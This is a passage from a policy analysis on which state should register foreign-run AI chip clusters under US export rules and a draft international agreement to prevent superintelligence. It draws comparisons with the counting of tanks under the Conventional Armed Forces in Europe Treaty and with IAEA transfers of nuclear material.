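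| In Norway, run by a Norwegian company for a Chinese customer | Norway | Norway | China |
| In Malaysia, run by a Chinese company's subsidiary for Malaysian customers | Malaysia | China | Malaysia |

Only the customer test connects the second and third clusters to China. The Norwegian cluster's host and operator belong to the same state, so it is not an enclave cluster, and Norway and China could both make honest declarations without saying who uses it.

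The American-run cluster in Malaysia shows why the new rule needed this test. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. But it exempts companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States if the exporter reports the shipments. The licence requirement would therefore apply only because of the cluster's Chinese customer, not because of its location or its operator's headquarters.

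BIS anticipated some ways around the threshold. It adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, and it covers indirect access, so access through an intermediary can still count. If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive, the owner or operator may need a licence then. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, is exempt.

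The rule does not set a total for China, so BIS can avoid several questions that a count would raise. If a Norwegian data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents rents 1,000 to a Chinese company, the rental is enough to trigger the licence requirement for new chips. Assigning all 100,000 to China would greatly overstate its compute, so an agreement that counted compute by state would have to divide the site among its customers' states. Chips waiting for a customer would then be assigned to no state, even though the operator could put them to use within minutes.

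## The draft agreement to prevent superintelligence and its chip register

Under the diffusion rule, a single US agency would have kept every account. An international agreement would rely on reports from many governments, and each would first have to decide which clusters to report as its own. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, drafted the full text of such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft has fifteen articles and a commentary.

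The draft aims to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would collect reports from the parties and coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues wrote the draft as an example for negotiators and acknowledged that the political will for it did not yet exist.

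### What each party must register

Article V covers any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each party must ensure that all such clusters "within their jurisdiction" are in facilities it has declared to the technical body. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, it must file a register of its clusters. The register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. The party must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before transferring any chips. The technical body must approve the transfer.

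The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is far below what outsiders can reliably detect. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find clusters of about 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Their timetable allows two years to find the smallest clusters, although Article V sets a 120-day deadline. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the threshold falls, finding hidden capacity is the first part of such a regime to fail. The register would therefore depend heavily on honest declarations for small clusters.

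The draft sets no cap on a country's total compute, so a duplicate entry would do little harm, but a missing one would leave a cluster unmonitored. The required entries do not include the operator or its nationality. The Saudi hub register would have the opposite gap, since it would list the foreign state but apparently not the capacity.

### Whose jurisdiction?

Article II defines twenty terms, including "AI chips" and "training run", but not "jurisdiction", which could refer to territory or to the operator's nationality. Richardson and colleagues describe the operator's nationality as a jurisdictional "hook" into data centres abroad. Other passages in the draft give some clues to which meaning Scher and colleagues intended.

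| Passage | Wording | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Article I, on the general ban | "within their borders and jurisdictions" | Jurisdiction extends beyond territory |
| Article IV, on training | "any entity within its jurisdiction" | Territory or nationality |
| Article V, on the register | "their" clusters | Territory or nationality |
| Article XV, on withdrawal | A state removes clusters "from its territory" | Territory |
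| Appendix D, on finding chips | Each country searches "within its borders" | Territory |

The register is probably better read as counting chips by where they are located, because the passages about finding and removing chips refer to places. But a state that preferred to count them by operator could point to Article I, where "jurisdictions" would be redundant if it meant the same as "borders".

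### An enclave cluster under Article V

In the example from the first section, a company from state O runs a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in state H. The cluster appears on the register exactly once if both states interpret "jurisdiction" the same way.

If H registers chips by territory and O by nationality, both register the cluster. The technical body can match the serial numbers and merge the two entries. Where serial numbers are missing, the location and type of chip would usually be enough to match the entries. The entries might still differ for a while because the states file on different dates. If the company moves 5,000 chips out after H files but before O does, H's register shows 100,000 and O's shows 95,000. The notice of the transfer would explain the difference.

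If the host state, H, registers clusters by nationality and the operating state, O, registers them by territory, neither registers this cluster, and the technical body has no entries to compare. A smaller cluster of perhaps 200 chips in a rented room might stay off the register for years. Even if inspectors found it, they would struggle to show which state had broken Article V.

A cluster could also drop off the register when its operator changes. The draft requires the technical body to track every "sale or transfer" of AI chips between or within parties, so it should learn of a sale even if the chips stay where they are. But O's company might keep the chips and hire a company from H to run them, which is neither a sale nor, on an ordinary reading, a transfer. If both states counted by operator, O would remove the cluster from its register, and the cluster would go unregistered unless H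 knew to add it.

### Do the rules on inspections and research close the gap?

Article X is much clearer about who must admit inspectors. Any party may request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, and if the Executive Council agrees, the nation hosting the site must grant access within 24 hours. H, not O, is therefore responsible for opening a site in H, whatever "jurisdiction" means.

But an inspection requires credible information about dangerous AI activities, and a missing register entry does not provide it. The duty to admit inspectors also does not determine who should have registered the cluster. If H had given the site embassy-like protection, as Saudi Arabia proposes for some hubs, H would have one day to admit inspectors to premises that its own officials had promised not to enter.

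Because the Council needs consensus, the United States could block an inspection of an American-run cluster in a third country, and China could do the same for a Chinese-run one. The inspected party must also approve the inspectors, but the draft does not specify whether O has a role in that approval when the site is in H and the trade secrets belong to O's company.

In their commentary, Scher and colleagues quote the equivalent rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers a state's territory and any other place under its "jurisdiction or control". That wording treats territory and jurisdiction as separate grounds. Article X of the draft agreement uses only the site's location, which suits inspections but does not help with Article V.

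The rules on research come closer to dealing with enclave clusters. Article VIII forbids parties from assisting prohibited AI research, including by funding, hosting or supervising it, or by providing chips. The commentary gives the example of a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second to operate chips remotely in a third. Scher and colleagues want each of the three states to be responsible for preventing the part that happens within its jurisdiction.

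This overlap is deliberate, and it works because three states can all forbid the same project without anyone having to add up their answers. The overlap does not extend to the register. A cluster that only runs existing AI models for customers involves no prohibited research, so Article VIII does not require any state to report it, although Article V still requires someone to.

### A training run in two states

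Article IV limits the number of calculations used to train an AI model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ must be reported to the technical body in advance and need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility. Smaller runs need neither. (A lower ban, at 10²³, applies to further training of models that already exist.)

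Suppose a developer splits a run equally between clusters in H and O, and each government measures only the calculations on its own soil.

| Whole run | Share in each state | What each state sees | What Article IV requires for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10²² | 0.8 × 10²² | A run too small to report | Report and approval |
| 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | A run that needs approval | Prohibition |

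The larger run would be easier to catch because each state would have to submit the training code and data for its half, and the technical body could see that the halves belonged together. At the rates Scher and colleagues use, the developer would need a little over nine days to finish with 1,000 H100-equivalents at each site. The smaller run is more likely to escape notice because neither state would send a report.

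The definitions in Article II rule out measuring each half separately. A training run is a single computational process wherever the chips are, and chips "networked to perform workloads together" form one cluster, so the limits apply to the whole run. But the draft does not specify which state must add up the parts. If one company from O ran both halves, nationality would be the better test, since O could require the company to report the total. If a company from H and a company from O each ran half, neither test would make one state responsible for counting the whole run.

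The register has the same problem. Two sites with 16 H100-equivalents each are too small to register individually, but networked together they form a cluster of 32, which Article V covers. Together they could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about a year, while one site would take about two. Each host state would see only a site below the threshold, and a joint entry would need to list two locations in two states.

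Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect progress in distributed training to let many data centres act as one. They warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, which is one reason they favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. A complete list of chips would help, but someone would still have to work out which chips were training the same model.

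### How the parties would settle a dispute

Under Article XI, a party with a concern notifies the suspected party, the Executive Council and the head of the technical body. The suspected party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If this doesn't resolve the concern, the complaining party can ask the Council to help. The Council can share information, ask the technical body for more documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which may include military force.

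This procedure is fast, but it is designed for cases where one party accuses another of a breach. If a third state asked H about the unregistered cluster, H could reply within five days that the cluster was O's. The third state would then have to ask O, which could say it was H's. Article XI has no rule for deciding whose cluster it is when both states claim it or when neither does.

The Council could still decide the matter, but only if its members agreed. If an American company ran a cluster in China, the Council's only two initial members would be the host state and the operator's state. Scher and colleagues based the article partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also encourages parties to refer disputes to the International Court of Justice as appropriate, but their own text does not mention a court.

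The gap might be easier to fix in advance than in a dispute. The technical body can propose changes to "technical definitions" used in Article V, and any Council member can veto them. The body could try to define "jurisdiction" this way, though a party might object that which state is responsible is not a technical question. In that case the Council would have to amend the agreement, again by consensus.

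### Who declares in other proposals

An earlier draft treaty, Miotti's (2023) *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, gives even less guidance on this question. It would require each state to report the "amount and locations" of large concentrations of advanced hardware, but it has no test for which state should report which hardware. States would negotiate a protocol for investigations "within their borders" and regulate developers operating under their "jurisdiction", but the draft doesn't connect either territory or jurisdiction to the declarations. It leaves much of the monitoring to a future international agency, and disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means.

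Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, focus on how to check declarations. Inspectors would compare the identifiers on chips with "declared inventories", but the paper does not specify who should declare them. It classifies on-site inspections as methods that need the suspected nation's approval. For an enclave cluster, the suspected nation might be the operator's state, while the host controlled access. The paper leaves institutional design and dispute handling to future work.

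*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts with organisations instead of states. Companies and other bodies that own or use large amounts of AI compute would separately declare what they own and what they use. A cloud company and its customer could then both report the same chips without inflating the total, provided the total counted only the ownership declarations. But the paper does not assign each cluster to a state, and it leaves open which organisations should carry out the verification.

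The proposal includes a way to attribute violations. If a customer breaks the rules on rented chips, the cloud provider or the host government would have a duty to report it. The rationale is that either can reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its chips or territory before an international inspector does. Failure to report would suggest that the provider or government was complicit. This helps assign blame after a violation, but a host that did not know about a cluster could not report what happened there.

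*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explicitly prioritises the legal entity that owns and operates data centres over their physical location. It focuses on compute providers because they already hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. From these records, a provider could probably work out whether a customer was training a large model and how much compute it had used. In a treaty, this approach would favour attributing compute to its operator. But developers could move to countries with less oversight, so Heim and colleagues consider adoption by many governments essential.

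| Proposal | Who declares | How it connects a cluster to a state |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Each party | "Within their jurisdiction", undefined |
| Miotti | Each party | No test for declarations |
| Wasil and colleagues | Not specified | Not specified |
| Baker and colleagues | Organisations that own or use compute | No general test, but host governments may have to report violations |
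| Heim and colleagues | Compute providers | Through regulation of the provider |

This gap exists partly because most of these researchers were studying whether inspectors could detect cheating, and they left legal and institutional questions to others. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals also excludes legal and sovereignty problems, so it would not have revealed the gap.

### The case for leaving the term broad

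Scher and colleagues give no specific reason for leaving "jurisdiction" undefined. Their general reason for leaving details open is that governments and experts would have to negotiate them. They compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left inspection details to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

A broad term could also reach clusters that a territorial rule would miss. Suppose a company from O, a party to the agreement, already runs a cluster in a country that has not joined. No party would have to register it under a territorial rule, but O would if "jurisdiction" includes nationality. The draft's restrictions on selling chips to non-parties would not cover this cluster, because its chips are already there.

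A broad definition may also help with politically sensitive territory. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement without signing, much as it has with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A definition based on state territory could force the United States and China to argue over Taiwan's status before they registered any chips.

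These advantages depend on states accepting a duty to register every cluster over which they have a valid claim to jurisdiction. Two states would then be responsible for an enclave cluster, and it would go unregistered only if both failed. The draft does not impose that duty, so each state can interpret "jurisdiction" in whichever way leaves the cluster to the other. Negotiators could keep the broad term and add a rule for overlapping claims.

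## Tanks stationed abroad under the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty

The draft AI agreement leaves open which state is responsible for equipment that one state runs in another's territory. Arms-control negotiators in Europe faced the same question, because armies often keep tanks in allied countries. Their main agreement was the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed on 19 November 1990. It limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains.

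### The 1990 counting rule

The treaty gave both alliances the same limits, including 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles and 20,000 pieces of artillery. Each alliance then divided its limits among its members, and a tank abroad counted against its owner's share. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From Treaty Signature to Ratification*, the United States declared 5,904 tanks in November 1990 and Canada declared 77. All of them were abroad, because neither country has territory in the treaty area.

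The treaty's limits for zones within Europe also applied to each alliance as a whole. An American tank in Germany was a NATO tank in central Europe whether one counted it by owner or by host, so the choice did not affect the most important limits.

Article III set the counting rule. Every weapon of the five kinds inside the treaty area counted unless it fell under one of seven exceptions. These covered weapons that were:

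- still in manufacture
- only for research and development
- in historical collections
- awaiting disposal
- awaiting export
- in the hands of internal security forces (some vehicles and helicopters only)
- passing through the area for no more than seven days

A state's use of the exceptions had to match its normal practice. An American legal analysis, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, gives the example of a country that had kept about 50 tanks for research and suddenly exempted 500. On the American reading, a state that left equipment out of its count had to prove that an exception applied. The draft AI agreement does not require such proof from a state that leaves a cluster off its register.

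### How the Soviet Union left out 6,000 weapons

The dispute over this rule began as soon as the states had signed the treaty. Delegations had exchanged their data in Vienna's Hofburg Palace on 18 November 1990, the day before the signing, and within days several suspected that the Soviet Union had understated its forces.

The Soviet figures left out more than 6,000 items in the treaty area. The Soviet High Command had recently moved three army divisions to the naval infantry and set up a new coastal defence force with 813 tanks. Soviet diplomats argued that the treaty did not cover naval units. They classed the armoured vehicles of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the country's land-based nuclear missiles, as internal security equipment.

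In February 1991 the Soviet Union corrected its data and accepted that some of the missing weapons counted under the treaty, including those of DOSAAF, a paramilitary training society. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments*, the Soviet Union still left out almost 5,500 items. The published figures for each force add up to 5,457.

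| Soviet force | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |
| Civil defence | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 933 | 3,444 | 1,080 |

(One account gives the rocket forces 1,791 vehicles, but 1,701 is the figure in the Soviet government's own statement, and it fits the total better.)

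The other 21 signatories rejected the Soviet reading. Article III counted weapons by location and type and exempted only a few kinds of unit.

They were also worried about a much larger group of weapons that the treaty did not cover. Between January 1989 and the signing, the Soviet Union had moved 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured combat vehicles and 25,000 pieces of artillery east of the Urals, according to its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991). The tanks moved equalled almost four-fifths of the number it declared west of the Urals, which was 20,694.

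Moving the tanks was legal because no treaty existed yet, and any state that knows the date of a future count could do something similar. The changes also cut the number of Soviet units and sites open to inspection from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000.

### The settlement of June 1991

The treaty had created a Joint Consultative Group in Vienna, where all members could discuss complaints and unclear provisions. But the United States and the Soviet Union worked out most of the settlement between themselves over several months. The other signatories accepted it at a special conference on 14 June 1991. The United States wanted a practical solution that let both governments keep their own reading of Article III.

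The first part was a legally binding promise, the *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991). The Soviet Union could keep its naval and coastal weapons but had to hold that many fewer elsewhere. Its overall limit was 13,150 tanks, so if the naval and coastal units kept all 933 of theirs, the rest of its forces could have at most 12,217. This had the same effect as counting the 933 toward the limit, although the Soviet government never conceded that they counted.

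The Soviet Union also had to remove a further 3,738 weapons, equal to its naval and coastal holdings. For 753 of these, all armoured vehicles, it only had to take out the seats on one side and weld in ammunition racks, after which the vehicles no longer counted. The rocket forces could keep their 1,701 vehicles outside the limits but could not add to them. To prevent a repeat, the statement provided that land-based weapons in the treaty area would count "irrespective of assignment" unless a specific exception applied.

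The second part was a Soviet pledge to the Joint Consultative Group to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 pieces of artillery east of the Urals by the end of 1995. Those 14,500 items were about a quarter of what the Soviet Union had moved. It also promised not to store the rest in sets that whole units could quickly take back west. It promised other states "sufficient visible evidence" of the destruction but gave them no right to inspect it.

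Russia inherited the pledge and missed the deadline. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* reports that General Dmitri Kharchenko told the consultative group, six weeks before the end of 1995, that Russia could not afford to finish. He added that weather and neglect had already made the equipment useless. The group discussed his request for more time but did not agree on it. A review conference in May 1996 accepted a new deadline of 2000, and Russia agreed to display the weathered vehicles with their hatches and engine covers open.

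Russia formally met the pledge in 2000, partly by destroying armoured vehicles in place of tanks, and eliminated the last of the tanks in 2003 (Lachowski 2008, *Conventional arms control*).

The settlement was slow but mostly worked, partly because everybody agreed the weapons were Soviet. The governments only had to decide whether the weapons counted and how many to get rid of.

### Weapons that no state declared

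After the Soviet Union broke up, separatists held Transnistria in Moldova, Abkhazia and South Ossetia in Georgia, and Nagorno-Karabakh in Azerbaijan. Their forces had weapons of types the treaty limited. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Gudauta Base and Unaccounted-for Treaty-Limited Equipment*, the Russian military handed over the arsenals in Moldova and Georgia, and the Armenian military handed over the one in Azerbaijan.

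Diplomats called these weapons "unaccounted for and uncontrolled". Moldova, Georgia and Azerbaijan had the legal claim to the territory but could not enter it to count them. The separatist authorities were not parties to the treaty, and neither Russia nor Armenia declared the weapons as its own. Territorial attribution therefore assigned the weapons to states that could not reach them, and operator attribution assigned them to no party to the treaty.

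A state could also reduce its declared holdings in another country to zero without removing all the weapons. The U.S. State Department's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) found that Russia had withdrawn or destroyed all its declared treaty equipment in Moldova by the end of 2001. But in October 2009, Moldova's ambassador was still asking the consultative group to deal with the equipment the Transnistrian authorities had received. Russia's declaration for Moldova could have been accurate because Russia no longer listed those weapons as its own.

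The best available figures are for Nagorno-Karabakh. In 2007 Azerbaijan estimated how many weapons Armenia was hiding there, and Lachowski compares the estimate with the limits on Armenia's entire army.

| | Azerbaijan's estimate for Nagorno-Karabakh | Armenia's total limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | up to 316 | 220 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | up to 324 | 220 |
| Artillery | up to 322 | 285 |

Azerbaijan was a party to the conflict and no inspector could check its numbers, so they are best treated as an upper bound. Some of the weapons certainly existed. Dunay's *The CFE Process after the Second Review Conference of the Treaty* reports that Russia secretly supplied 84 tanks, 50 armoured infantry fighting vehicles and 72 pieces of artillery to Armenian troops in the area between 1994 and 1996. A former Russian defence minister later admitted the transfers. These 206 items would be about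 a fifth of Azerbaijan's estimate.

Figures for Transnistria, Abkhazia and South Ossetia are harder to find. Russia reported 141 tanks, 481 armoured combat vehicles and 166 pieces of artillery at its bases in Georgia in 1999, but those were counted as Russia's and do not indicate what the separatists had.

The consultations achieved little. At the 2001 review conference, the members agreed that the situation "adversely affects the operation of the Treaty", but their conclusions named no states. Azerbaijan wanted the weapons in Nagorno-Karabakh to count against Armenia's limits and complained that the consultative group had made no real progress. Armenia replied that the weapons were not known to be uncontrolled, and so were "simply an accounting problem" until someone decided which state's account they belonged to. Dunay notes that Russia did not respond on the issue.

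Armenia also objected to settling the status of territory through "technical and definitional tricks". The objection was reasonable, because any way of recording the weapons implied a political claim. If Armenia had declared them, it would have admitted to keeping forces in Azerbaijan without permission and, by Azerbaijan's figures, would have exceeded its limits. Azerbaijan could hardly take responsibility for weapons that faced its own army. Giving the Karabakh authorities a separate account would have meant treating them as a state.

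The gap also affected declared weapons. Azerbaijan argued that it could not meet all its obligations while the conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh lasted, and in January 2010 it declared over 160 more tanks and about 140 more artillery pieces than its limits allowed. The U.S. State Department doubted that the main disputes with Armenia could be resolved without a political settlement. The two sides reached no settlement, and Azerbaijan retook the region by force in 2023.

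The same split between legal title and control complicated inspections. Russia kept a base at Gudauta, in the part of Georgia that Abkhaz separatists held. At times Russia told other governments that Georgia would have to guarantee inspectors' safety, although Georgia did not control the area.

### A national and a territorial limit for each tank

By the late 1990s the alliance limits no longer made sense. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had joined NATO, but the treaty still counted their weapons with Russia's. On 19 November 1999, thirty states signed a new version, the OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999). (The OSCE is the European security organisation at whose summit they signed it.)

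The adapted treaty gave each state a national ceiling for the weapons it owned anywhere in the treaty area. Each state with territory in the area also had a territorial ceiling for the tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery on its soil, whoever owned them. The United States had a national ceiling of 1,812 tanks and no territorial ceiling. Luxembourg could own no tanks but could host up to 143. According to Boese's *Executive Summary of the Adapted Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty*, aircraft and helicopters had only national ceilings because NATO thought they moved too easily for anyone to verify a territorial one.

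Suppose state O owns 900 tanks and keeps 50 of them in state H. State H owns 250 tanks and keeps them all at home.

| | O | H | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks the state owns (national ceiling) | 900 | 250 | 1,150 |
| Tanks on its territory (territorial ceiling) | 850 | 300 | 1,150 |

The 50 tanks count against both O's national ceiling and H's territorial ceiling. Each row includes every tank once and nobody adds the rows together, so no tank is double-counted.

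Comparing the two sums can also reveal a weapon that only one state reports. If H left out O's tanks, the second row would add up to 1,100, and the difference of 50 would show that something was missing. But if O and H both left them out, each row would add up to 1,100 and the comparison would show nothing wrong. It therefore cannot detect weapons that neither state reports, such as those that went missing in Nagorno-Karabakh.

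If H's national and territorial ceilings are both 300, its own 250 tanks and O's 50 fill its territory. To own 300, H would have to send O's tanks home or keep 50 of its own abroad. Boese counted twenty states that set their two ceilings equal. The treaty's tables show 19 that did so for all three kinds of ground weapon and 21 for tanks. Poland's two ceilings, for example, were both 1,730 tanks, so it could have hosted 100 American tanks only if it kept no more than 1,630 of its own at home.

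This reassured Russia that NATO's new members could not add large foreign forces to full-sized armies of their own. The trade-off was often mild, because many armies were well below their ceilings. In 1999, NATO's members together had 64,091 weapons of the five kinds, against a combined limit of 79,967.

### Reports, consent and exceptions

The adapted treaty required both the owner and the host to report each tank stationed abroad. Every quarter, each state would report how many of its ground weapons were actually in each country, and each host would report how many weapons were on its territory, both its own and other states'. Both reports would give the numbers as of the same day, such as 1 January, and would be due by the end of that month. Using the same date would have avoided the false mismatches that can arise under the draft AI agreement. Between reports, a change of 30 tanks in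 any country would require a notice within five working days.

A host state that was below its territorial ceiling could let other states use the unused part. It had to announce how much each state could use and for how long, and it could not promise the same part twice. The tanks' owner therefore knew in advance which host's ceiling they would count against.

Article I(3) required the host's explicit consent, in advance and for as long as the weapons stayed, unless international law or a UN Security Council resolution provided another basis. The original treaty already banned forces from staying without consent, but the adapted version tied consent to the notices. A host that wanted to disown foreign tanks could no longer claim to have agreed to their presence while staying silent about them.

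Some weapons escaped the territorial ceilings for a while:

- Ground weapons in transit did not count against the countries they crossed if they spent no more than 21 days in any one country and 42 days in total. If they were going to a country inside the treaty area, they had to fit under its ceiling on arrival.
- Weapons on a peace operation under a UN or OSCE mandate did not count against the host's ceiling.
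- Exercises and temporary deployments could take a host over its ceiling by up to 153 tanks, or in exceptional circumstances by 459 in some countries.

In each of these cases the tank normally stayed on its owner's national account, so it was still counted even if it was missing from the territorial accounts. The exception was a weapon that crossed the whole treaty area within seven days, which was not counted in either type of account.

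To cover weapons that nobody declared, Article IV(2) required every item in the treaty area to be "accounted for and controlled by a State Party" and to count against a national ceiling. States could transfer weapons within the area only to other parties, which would have ruled out handing tanks to separatists. If a state could not exercise its authority over some weapons, any other state could raise the matter in the consultative group or at a special conference, and the first state would still be bound by its obligations.

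Article IV(2) rules out a weapon belonging to no one, but the phrase "a State Party" does not specify which state it belongs to. Armenia and Azerbaijan could both have accepted the article and still disagreed about who had to declare the tanks in Nagorno-Karabakh.

### Why the adapted treaty never took effect

The adapted treaty never entered into force. All thirty signatories had to ratify it, and only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine did. NATO's members refused to ratify it until Russia kept the promises it made at the 1999 Istanbul summit to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia argued that these promises were separate from the treaty. It closed several bases in Georgia but kept Gudauta, and its troops stayed in Transnistria. The two-limit system therefore failed partly because Russia kept troops and equipment in countries that did not want them.

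Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty on 12 December 2007 and by late 2010 had rejected 90 requests for inspections. In 2015 it stopped attending the consultative group, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced*. Russia withdrew from the treaty in November 2023, and NATO's members suspended their participation in response.

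Russia and NATO blame each other. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, held the United States and its allies responsible in TASS's *US, its allies to blame if CFE Treaty ceases to exist* (2023). The European Leadership Network's *After withdrawal, what* acknowledges that NATO could perhaps have opened the ratification process instead of collectively banning it.

The war in Georgia in August 2008 illustrates how the two limits might have worked. The adapted treaty would have put a special limit on Russian ground weapons in border regions that included the North Caucasus. After the war, two Russian units in those regions seem to have moved most of their weapons into Abkhazia and South Ossetia. The U.S. State Department concluded that Russia was therefore probably below the special limit.

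Under a territorial count alone, Russia could have lowered its total by moving the weapons. A national count would still have included them in Russia's total, and the adapted treaty also made each owner responsible for ensuring that its weapons abroad stayed within the host's ceiling. But Russia had recognised the two regions as independent states, so it could have claimed that the weapons were no longer in Georgia.

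There is good evidence that governments can count tanks by owner and check the results. By 1999 the original treaty had led to the destruction of more than 70,000 weapons, and Dunay reports that nearly 94% of inspections left no doubt about compliance. The paired ceilings and matching quarterly reports have no such record, so nobody knows how often owners and hosts would have filed different numbers, or whether the consultative group could have resolved the differences.

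An AI agreement could borrow the idea of two separate limits, but tanks are easier to assign to a country. The government that owns a tank usually operates and uses it too, so the tank clearly belongs in that country's national total. The owner, operator and customer of a cluster of AI chips may be companies from three countries, and negotiators would have to choose which company's country the cluster counts toward before they could calculate national totals.

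## Nuclear material and foreign-run reactors under international safeguards

Uranium is usually harder to assign to a state than the tanks European negotiators counted, because it may pass through plants in several countries before it reaches a reactor, and a company from yet another country may run that reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. For these checks, called safeguards, the agency keeps an account for each state and transfers material between accounts when it moves from one country to another.

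### When responsibility passes

The rules come from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972), the model for the agreements that states without nuclear weapons sign with the Agency under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Each state accepts safeguards on the civilian nuclear material within its territory, under its jurisdiction or "under its control anywhere". On its own, this wording could cause the same overlap as the draft AI agreement. For example, a reactor in Türkiye run by a Japanese state company would be on Turkish territory and arguably under Japanese control.

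The accounts use a narrower test. Under paragraph 41, the Agency keeps one inventory of all safeguarded material "in the State", whatever its origin. Under paragraph 91, exactly one state is responsible at any time for material moving between two states. The sending state is responsible until the receiving state takes over. The two states choose when that happens, for example when a ship leaves port, but it cannot be later than the material's arrival at its destination.

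A state does not become responsible for nuclear material merely because the material crosses its territory or waters, or travels under its flag or in its aircraft. Without this rule, every country along the route could add the same cask to its accounts. If the cask disappeared in a third country's port, the sender or receiver, whichever was responsible at the time, would have to report the loss.

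### One shipment through the reports

Suppose state A sends state B 10,000 kg of uranium enriched to 4%, meaning that 4% of it is the kind that readily sustains a chain reaction. Both states must notify the Agency in advance if a transfer exceeds one "effective kilogram", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons grade. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. This shipment comes to 10,000 × 0.04², or 16 effective kilograms, which is above the threshold.

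A normally notifies the Agency at least two weeks before it prepares the uranium for shipping. B must notify the Agency by the day it takes responsibility for the uranium. Both notices must include the point of handover, which the draft AI agreement does not require in its 14-day notice for chip transfers. The Agency may check and seal the cargo but may not delay it.

Each state then files an inventory change report within 30 days of the end of the month. State A records an export to State B, and State B records an import from State A. The Agency pairs the two entries, a process called transit matching.

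B will probably not measure exactly 10,000 kg, because two sets of scales rarely agree. If B measured 9,990 kg and entered that figure as the import, the entries would not match and 10 kg would drop out of the world total. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) recommends that the receiver enter the sender's figure first and correct it afterwards. B's later balance report shows the correction on a separate line.

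| Line in B's balance report | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Stock at the start, physically checked | 50,000 |
| Import, at A's figure | +10,000 |
| Stock according to the books | 60,000 |
| Shipper/receiver difference | −10 |
| Adjusted book stock | 59,990 |
| Stock at the end, physically checked | 59,985 |
| Material unaccounted for | 5 |

The difference between the two states' scale readings therefore stays separate from the 5 kg that B cannot explain at its own plant. Inspectors may investigate the causes of both.

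The physical check also catches a shipment that A and B both kept out of their reports, because A's books would still show the 10,000 kg and a stocktake at A's plant would find it missing. Matching would miss the shipment because the Agency would have no entries to compare, just as with a tank that neither its owner nor its host declared. The physical check works only for material that was already on somebody's account.

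When an entry is missing, the Agency reminds both states. Every quarter, it sends the receiving state a list of shipments that other states report having sent there. Twice a year, it tells the sending state which of its exports remain unconfirmed. Gilligan and colleagues complain that some cases stay open for years or decades, and recommend that each state name one contact person for these cases.

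In one exercise for officials, a state reports a uranium export, but the ship then breaks down and returns to port. The uranium is back in the sending state, whose records show that it has left, and no other state will report receiving it. Until the sending state corrects its report, no state's account includes the uranium.

If A and B disagreed about who was responsible, the model agreement would do little to resolve the dispute directly. A state can take a question to the Agency's Board. Paragraph 22 also provides for binding arbitration by three arbitrators, but only between a state and the Agency. A and B would have separate agreements, and neither agreement would bring them before the same tribunal.

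### How many transfers stay unmatched

The fullest published counts are forty years old. In 1986 Nardi, in *Transferencias internacionales de materiales nucleares*, reported how many records of international shipments the Agency had matched by the end of May that year. (One physical shipment often needs several records.)
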